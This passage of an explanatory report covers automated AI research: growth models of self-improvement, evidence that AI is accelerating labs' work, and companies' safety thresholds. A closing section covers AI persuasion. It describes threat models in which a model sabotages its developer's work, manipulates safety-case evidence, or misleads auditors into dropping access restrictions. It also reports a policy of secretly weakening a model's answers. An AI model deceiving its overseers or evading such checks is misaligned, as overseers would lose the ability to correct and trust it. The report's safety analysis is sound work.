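where c is a constant. The return to research effort is λ (lambda). If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if λ is lower, extra researchers add less because they duplicate each other's work. The other parameter, β (beta), measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce.

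While people do the research, R grows only as fast as a company can hire. Once AI does it, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is greater than β, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing AI workforce can make up for, and progress slows. The table works this out for β = 1, assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

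| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times | 2.9 years | 10 years |

A fairly small difference in λ therefore determines whether the process runs away or fades. With λ at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 46 months. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so something outside the equation has to stop the process before then.

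Even in the accelerating case, progress speeds up gradually at first. If each generation of models is one doubling and the first takes 12 months, a generation does not shrink to 6 months until the sixth, nearly four years later. The six-month safeguard would start to arrive late only after that. More abrupt scenarios usually involve a sudden jump in research effort when AI first replaces people, or AI researchers that become more skilled as well as more numerous.

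### What could slow the loop

**Compute for experiments.** Researchers need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress only about 3.5 times faster.

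In the growth model, this would make λ equal to 0.55, so the loop would accelerate only if β were below 0.55. But more efficient software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it did so at the same rate as it multiplied AI researchers, the two exponents would add up to 1, and the loop would accelerate for any β below 1. Much of the dispute about an "intelligence explosion" is therefore about whether companies can learn what they need from experiments that use little compute.

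Historical data can't easily settle this, because AI companies have increased staff and compute together. As a simplification, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and compute are about equally important, which gives a λ of 0.5 with compute fixed.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that compute is already scarce. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, the compute used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed compute went to other models, so researchers evidently had other uses for it.

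Tasks that AI cannot speed up limit how much it can accelerate research. If AI makes nine-tenths of a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only about five times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the gain could not exceed ten times, a limit known as Amdahl's law. For now, the slow part includes choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that research judgement may be one more skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires.

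Chips can perform only so many operations per second, so software cannot become more efficient forever. Chip factories and power grids also take years to build. Because of these limits, the feedback loop of AI improving AI will eventually level off. That is reassuring only if it happens before AI reaches dangerous capabilities, and a tenfold gain might be enough to reach some of those.

### How much of the research AI does now

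The most striking figures that companies publish about automated research are often the least informative. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But even if AI writes most of the code, research may hardly speed up if people then spend their time waiting for experiments. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

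A July note from METR (2026) estimates what that rise might mean. In one scenario, AI makes coding at least 23 times faster, but researchers' overall speed rises only 2.75 times because other work limits their progress and takes up much of the time they save. Kwa, who wrote the note, says others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Researchers' own estimates are not much more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked how Anthropic had worded the question and how long staff had spent answering it. One good reason for caution is that METR found, in an early 2025 experiment, that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) wrote in February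 that AI probably speeds developers up more now, but that its newer data are very weak evidence of how much, partly because of changes in who took part.

Success on real tasks is a better measure because it shows what work people can hand over to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that performance varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of the checks on training runs but failing at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

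Doubling the success rate does not double the speed of research, because someone still has to find out which half of the tasks failed, and longer tasks usually need supervision. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes.

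Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. The best model's choice was judged better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, however, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

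### Whether progress is speeding up

None of these figures directly measures how fast models improve. The best attempt to measure this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

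The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

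METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR did disclose the redactions and how much they mattered. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low.

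The 80% figure is particularly open to dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments, and that AI's share falls below 50% once he allows for this. The disagreement matters for policy because his account favours rules that limit research compute. AI would still be an indirect cause of the extra spending.

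Epoch AI, a research organisation, offers another explanation for faster progress. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, seemingly because companies had switched to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The switch could explain part of METR's result, because METR's baseline includes earlier models. It is a less convincing explanation for a speed-up that began in late 2025, because reasoning models had been available for about a year by then.

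Google DeepMind also credits AI with part of its recent progress. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published in November 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term loosely, to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next AI systems. It also links this help to the lab's faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them any faster.

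The data make it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but they don't show how much, or whether the same is true across the industry. The estimate of a doubling applies to one company over one year, on tasks with clear answers.

### Forecasts

Doubling the pace of overall progress would require much more than a doubling of research productivity. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, estimates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in training compute has not sped up. Software progress also depends on compute for experiments, so research labour would have to be roughly four to nine times as productive. After several months of faster progress, the easy ideas would be gone and the required gain might be about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff report informally, although they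 may be overestimating, as developers have before.

The AI Futures Project has sharply revised its forecasts because of METR's findings. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI system that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly.

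By November, all the forecasters in the group expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

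Lifland and colleagues extended recent trends in research skill, automation and productivity, and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, which includes the feedback loop, gave a median of February 2027 when they required it to match METR's result, and a later date when they also accounted for the smaller acceleration they estimated for May 2026.

These methods are less independent than they appear. METR's report was the group's largest source of evidence, and several of the methods use data from Anthropic. The group estimates that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it was before. If Tadepalli is right, the figure is below about 1.5. In August, even the group's most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. A surprise that large could mean the model was wrong or the new estimate is too high. The forecasters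 favour the first explanation, but they published quickly and call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

The forecasts also cover only the first step towards catastrophe. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, something would still have to go wrong, such as a dangerous system passing inadequate tests. The evidence from 2026 makes a great acceleration in AI research considerably more likely than it seemed a year earlier. It is much less useful for estimating how often such an acceleration would end in disaster, which still depends on reasoning about how the harm would happen.

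### Faster safety research

The same automation could make AI safer. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher could help make its models behave as intended and build defences against dangerous AI. It also expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper for people around the world. Anthropic thinks systems able to automate AI research could apply their skills to other sciences, with large benefits for health care.

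There is some evidence that the safety benefits are real. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, although people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

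Safety research can keep pace while speeding up less than other research. In the earlier example, where AI makes model development five times faster, the company has 2.4 months to finish a safeguard that used to take 6, so safety work would need to go only two and a half times faster. But the company would still lose the six months it once had to spare, which were most of its allowance for mistakes.

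Whether safety research can manage even this depends on which parts of it AI can do. Agents excel at tasks where success can be clearly scored, as in Anthropic's experiment. A judgement that a model is safe is much harder to score, especially if the model may be hiding something. OpenAI accepts that it cannot assume safety work will keep up, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down.

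Anthropic also thinks that slowing down would probably be good if done effectively, but warns that a pause by one company might only let a less careful rival take the lead. A safety framework that banned automated research would carry that risk and would also delay safety research. A better rule would let a company use AI for research while limiting how far development can get ahead of its safeguards.

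## Thresholds and safeguards for automated AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all use AI in their own AI research, and each has defined a threshold at which this becomes dangerous. The thresholds differ, and the companies commit to very different responses when a model reaches them.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In April 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into three abilities: improving itself, acting alone for long periods, and copying itself. It explained that the danger from self-improvement, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, is different from the dangers of the other two and needs different tests. It gave full tracking only to self-improvement because it considered its threat models for the other two too immature for the same scrutiny.

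A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research and so improve itself recursively. OpenAI would accept as a sign of this an AI agent that does a research scientist's work at a superhuman level. It would also accept a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, if the company can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, which would take four weeks at the faster pace.

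OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator because such an agent could exist before it had sped up progress. The faster pace is a lagging indicator because the company can confirm it only after months of rapid progress.

OpenAI is working towards something close to its Critical level. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wants to build, by March 2028, an automated researcher that can set its own research questions. The intern may fall short of the mid-career engineer described in the High threshold, but the automated researcher could well meet the Critical threshold, which would trigger a halt in development.

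### Anthropic's changing definition

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and had revised it four times by July 2026. Its first policy, from 2023, focused on whether a model could survive and copy itself without help. The company came to think that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify stronger safeguards. It was more worried about systems that could significantly advance AI development, because progress might then outpace its ability to evaluate new models. It also expected skill at AI research to be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

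In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It would reach the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently software uses it.

The entry-level threshold lasted less than a year. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and replaced both thresholds with one.

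The new wording referred to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress. Cotra's estimate suggests that this is a much higher bar.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that a model can cross the threshold in two ways. It crosses if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses if Anthropic sees or expects a doubled rate of progress and three conditions hold:

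- The new rate is double what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and software efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective scale, their product, grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold.

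In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that AI would not cross the threshold merely by keeping the pace of progress constant as other sources of progress ran out. Its reason was that a steady trend might just continue, whereas it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One drawback of excluding steady progress is that AI could take over most of the research, leaving fewer people to check it, without crossing the threshold, as long as progress did not speed up and AI could not yet replace the whole research staff.

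METR's October 2026 estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration puts Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold, but other reasonable analyses of the data give figures well above or below it. The threshold is therefore hard to apply when it matters. The condition about what causes the acceleration is easier to meet. METR's guess about AI's share would satisfy it, and Tadepalli's lower figure might too.

### Google and Meta

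Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers automated AI research, an indirect pathway, because such research could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" and so contribute to several kinds of severe harm.

Google has two critical levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is now substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

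Google may consider its own progress as well as test results when deciding whether a model has reached either level. It does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a good guide to what a model can do. With biological weapons, by contrast, attackers may try harder than a company's testers to draw out a dangerous ability. Automated research is therefore easier to observe than many other dangers, at least from inside the company. But Google gives no figure for "substantially", so outsiders cannot tell whether the acceleration level applies to a lab whose chief already calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in its gains.

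In Meta's Loss of Control scenario, new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. Meta first checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If it can, Meta runs harder tests, such as whether the model can do research typical of a senior engineer improving AI at Meta, or whether AI progress has substantially accelerated. If the model passes these, Meta analyzes it further to decide whether to rate it High or Critical.

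Meta is the only one of the four to define acceleration by public evidence. It looks for models that reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' publication. This must happen across several fields, such as mathematics and science, and for at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Anyone can check whether these conditions are met, but models may top a benchmark quickly because it was too easy, and fast progress on benchmarks does not show that AI caused the progress.

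| Company | Lower level | Higher level | Response at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer's help | A superhuman research agent, or a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | None | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | Stronger security and monitoring, and risk reports with outside review; delay only in certain competitive situations |
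| Google | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do the work of any of its AI research teams | Very strong security, and a safety review before release or high-risk internal use |
| Meta | Software tasks of two hours or more, as a trigger for further tests | Work typical of a senior research engineer, or substantially faster progress | Further analysis; if Critical, continue only with validated safeguards |

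### How well it meets the inclusion criteria

Automated research clearly meets two of OpenAI's five criteria. The risk is plausible, because faster research could cause oversight to fail, and net new, because no company could replace its researchers with software before frontier AI.

It is more doubtful that automated AI research would lead to severe harm. Fast research does not itself injure anyone, so the harm would have to come from something a later model does, and OpenAI itself calls the consequences hard to predict. But OpenAI requires only one plausible route to severe harm, and a system outside human control would provide one. Meta avoids the question by assuming that a loss of control would eventually end in catastrophe.

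Whether the harm is irremediable depends on which outcome OpenAI has in mind. The company can stop training and catch up if its evaluations fall behind, but perhaps nobody can reverse a system's escape from human control. OpenAI calls the risk "potentially irremediable", which is weaker than its written criterion.

Measurability is the hardest criterion to meet. Companies can test a model's research skills and estimate how fast their models improve, but neither result shows whether oversight would fail. A more direct measure would compare the time a company needs to evaluate a model and build safeguards with the time before the next model arrives. Meta's scenario describes the gap between these two times, but its example tests do not measure it.

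On a strict reading, automated research might belong among OpenAI's Research Categories, which have no thresholds. The companies have included it in their frameworks based on reasoning about how the harm would happen.

### Is OpenAI's Critical threshold too high?

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the Critical level would come too late, that nobody could measure it, and that OpenAI alone would decide whether a model had reached it.

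The critique's first complaint is that, by its calculation, the lagging indicator could let about three years of progress accumulate before OpenAI had to act. That figure is right if "several months" means about seven, because seven months of research at five times the 2024 pace would produce 35 months' worth of progress. If it means three, the total is 15 months, which is still a lot to allow before a halt. The superhuman-agent criterion could trigger the halt earlier, but OpenAI does not say how it would recognise such an agent.

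That vagueness supports the complaint about measurement. OpenAI gives one example of a generational improvement, the step from o1 to o3, but no general definition, so it is unclear how to compare the gap between two later releases with that step. It does not define "several months" either.

The critique also contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI has promised to halt at its threshold, whereas Anthropic has mainly promised to investigate, protect its models and report.

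The difficulty of measuring acceleration is also the best argument for a high threshold. Halting development is the most drastic step in any framework, and a company should not have to take it because of a measurement error. Analyses of Anthropic's data vary so widely that a halt at twofold acceleration might depend on which analysis the company preferred. A fivefold acceleration would be hard to mistake. Requiring the acceleration to last for months also guards against a halt over a single jump, such as the one that came with reasoning models.

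These reasons support setting the halt high, but they do not justify requiring so little before it. Between High and Critical, research could become three or four times faster while the framework required only the security OpenAI must already have at High. If the pace doubled, the framework could require an outside review and a check on whether safeguards are keeping up. The company would lose little from a false alarm. Anthropic says of its own policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, may be sensible.

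The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon exceeds two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. This would provide a single number from outside the company. But that number measures performance on test tasks, which the previous section's figures show is only loosely related to faster research. Testers would also need enough tasks that take skilled people months to complete.

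On self-certification, the critique points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI has since announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), that four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These subjects are closely related to self-improvement, but OpenAI apparently still decides for itself how far AI has sped up its research.

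### Which safeguards fit

For biological weapons, the main safeguards stop outsiders from getting dangerous answers. This approach works poorly for automated research because the most important user is the developer. A model that refused to help with AI research would be useless to the company's staff, and the company could remove the refusals for internal use. Most requests from outsiders are harmless, since students and safety researchers train models in much the same way as anyone else.

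OpenAI's requirements reflect this. At High, it requires safeguards against misuse for biology and cybersecurity but only strong security for self-improvement.

Security measures are meant to stop someone from stealing a model and using it to build more powerful ones. Google recommends a security level for each of its thresholds, based on a scale from the think tank RAND. For the acceleration threshold it recommends level 3, which includes measures to stop anyone from gaining access alone. It doesn't recommend a stricter level partly because it expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models and tools, so stealing one model would help a thief less. For the automation threshold it recommends level 4, which further isolates the model and protects the data centre, even if this substantially hinders innovation. Google stresses that these measures work only if the whole industry adopts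 them.

Even perfect security against theft would not remove the dangers that arise inside the company. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that the threats behind its entry-level threshold generally involved sabotage by AI systems within the company and did not depend on theft. The safeguards against such sabotage are limits on what AI systems can access, records of what they do, and review of their work by people or other systems. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and use AI to look for problems. Google reviews high-risk internal uses of a model as well as releases.

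Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further than its own commitments. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that no insider, "up to and including the company’s CEO", could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Of all the measures in the four frameworks, this one most directly addresses the danger that automated research will concentrate power in a few people. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind a company's safety case, and could have manipulated the evidence.

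Halting development best addresses the problem of late safeguards because it gives people time to catch up. Of the four companies, only OpenAI still requires a halt when a model first reaches the threshold, regardless of what competitors do. Meta's 2025 framework listed "Stop" as the response to a Critical model, but the company changed this to "Develop with Mitigations" in 2026. Google requires adequate security for further development but applies its other safeguards only to releases and high-risk internal use.

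Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations. The first is when it has crossed the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case. It would then delay until it matched them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic reasons that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it remains free to pause anyway.

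OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests how the halt in its own framework might work. After the August pause in some training, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be adequate, so a Critical rating can lead to a short pause. A short pause may be enough for cyberattacks, where the company can test its defences against a model it already has. A model that automates research is harder to plan for, because the safeguards must also work on successors that do not exist yet.

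### Anthropic's limits on helping others build models

In June 2026 Anthropic tried restricting what its customers could do. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it disclosed measures that limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building systems that spread training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic said it did this because recent models can accelerate their own development (quoted in Willison 2026).

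Anthropic disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but critics objected that users would not know when it affected them. Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage under the title "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know".

Secretly weakening Claude's answers has a practical advantage over refusing openly, because open refusals prompt determined users to rephrase their requests. But honest users then cannot tell a deliberately weakened answer from the best Claude can do. A safety researcher might abandon a good idea because Claude had quietly helped less than it could. Unless Anthropic gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version, they might underestimate the model's research ability, making the danger that motivated the policy harder to track.

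The limits also serve Anthropic's commercial interests by hindering the development of competing models. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude for that purpose. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a company with the best model, if it really wants slower AI development, should keep its own organisation from using that model.

Anthropic's case against stopping unilaterally offers a partial defence. Limiting customers could also slow the spread of automated research to groups with weaker safeguards. But these limits would not address the feedback loop described in Anthropic's threshold, which would run mainly inside the company. They could even increase the danger of a decisive lead.

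Under Anthropic's policy, if the limits helped the company gain a clear lead with a model that had crossed the threshold, it would have to delay development until it could show that the risk was contained. This requirement tests the company's motives, and honoring it would answer much of Howard's criticism.

### OpenAI's revision and its proposals for shared standards

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It also intended to involve outside organisations. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

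In November, OpenAI published parts of the new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which described containing models during research, testing and monitoring them in internal use, and protecting against misuse after release. As of early December, the April 2025 text still appears to be the latest version of the framework itself, so the self-improvement thresholds would be unchanged.

OpenAI has meanwhile put more effort into industry-wide rules. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements, shared incident-reporting procedures, and compatible national and international standards. It specifically discussed recursive self-improvement, and one of the company's stated goals is to find ways to keep people in the loop. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead the work. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin,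 2026) reports that the proposal came days before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to brief the UN Security Council.

In another policy post, OpenAI promised to begin a voluntary effort with other developers, with or without government support, to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Such standards could address the weakness in Anthropic's commitments, because a company would have less reason to fear that a careless rival would overtake it.

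On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going further. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model had reached a threshold.

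A common measure might help with the complaint that nobody can compare one generation of models with the next. Perplexity is an imperfect choice because later training can greatly improve a model's research ability without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's choice for the first safety check is more promising because it would examine how well people can monitor a model. Fast research threatens this ability, among others, and OpenAI's present self-improvement thresholds do not measure it. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would lie and what a developer would have to show to pass.

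## How persuasive AI is, and how persuasion could lead to catastrophe

Automated research could lead to catastrophe by producing a more dangerous model, whereas a persuasive model could do so only by changing what people believe or do. It might influence millions of voters slightly or one official a great deal, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

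Persuasion is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes its forms by how they work. Rational persuasion openly offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief. A salesman who invents a rival buyer is deceiving his customer, while one who keeps the customer negotiating until midnight to wear him down may be manipulating him without lying.

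*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives the example of one model that supplies facts that help someone make a good decision about their health, and another that uses fear to push them into a bad one.

Manipulation can do harm even when it fails, because it treats the person's judgement as an obstacle. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm". If the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off, it also causes "outcome harm".

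A catastrophe would be an outcome harm, and persuasion could cause one without manipulation. For example, a model could argue for a disastrous war using only true facts, chosen to favour one side. The distinction between fair and unfair methods is therefore more useful for deciding what a model should be allowed to do than for estimating how much damage it could cause.

### Five routes to catastrophe

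The most familiar fear is that someone will use AI to sway public opinion on an election or a war. A government or party could use AI to hold millions of conversations that would once have required huge numbers of paid workers. For this to cause a catastrophe, the campaign must reach enough people and shift their views more than rival campaigns do, in a contest close enough for the difference to matter. The winner must then do something disastrous that the loser would have avoided. For a war, leaders must also follow public opinion, which they don't always do.

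A slower danger is that people stop agreeing on basic facts. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes synthetic text, images and video across most social media sites, much of it made to attract attention or rank high in searches. This material can cause wider harm without anyone intending it. If people come to doubt everything they read, they may ignore a true warning about a pandemic. In the formula given earlier, this would lower Q, the chance that humanity avoids permanent disaster after a severe catastrophe. It would therefore lead to permanent disaster only if some other catastrophe happened and distrust were so widespread that governments could not organise a response.

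An attacker could instead target a few people who control something dangerous, such as an official with authority over weapons, a soldier who guards them, or a laboratory worker with access to pathogens. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that a shortage of human workers has limited coercive campaigns against individuals, and that AI could remove this limit. To cause a catastrophe, the attacker must reach the right person and either persuade them to do something terrible or deceive them about what they are doing. The plan must also get past colleagues, and past rules that stop anyone from acting alone.

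Persuasion could also help a small group seize or keep power, since the group would need active supporters and would need soldiers and officials to obey or stand aside. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich organisations could buy access to the most persuasive models, and the companies that build the models could decide which positions their models promote. Equal access would solve only the first problem. For a catastrophe to follow, the group would also need to control enough force or institutions to hold on to power, and would have to use that power disastrously. Cheap persuasion might also help the group's opponents, since small activist groups could compete better with richer rivals.

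In the remaining route, a misaligned model misleads its own developer. It might convince the staff auditing it that a worrying test result was a fault in the test, or that a restriction on its access was no longer needed. This could lead to catastrophe only if the model had a dangerous aim, staff relied on its explanations, no independent check caught the mistake, and the safeguard they dropped had been preventing serious harm.

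### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that was trying to change their minds. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

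Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How companies trained the models afterwards mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The best tactic was telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence, which made them 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear gain from interaction, so the advantage of conversation may depend on how researchers set it up.

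Smaller developers can also build persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a listener's mind most. Using the reply it ranked highest at each turn raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. Training models only to copy persuasive conversations made no significant difference. However, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training on persuasive data made a misaligned model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive. That study was not preregistered, and it remains unclear which kinds of training work best.

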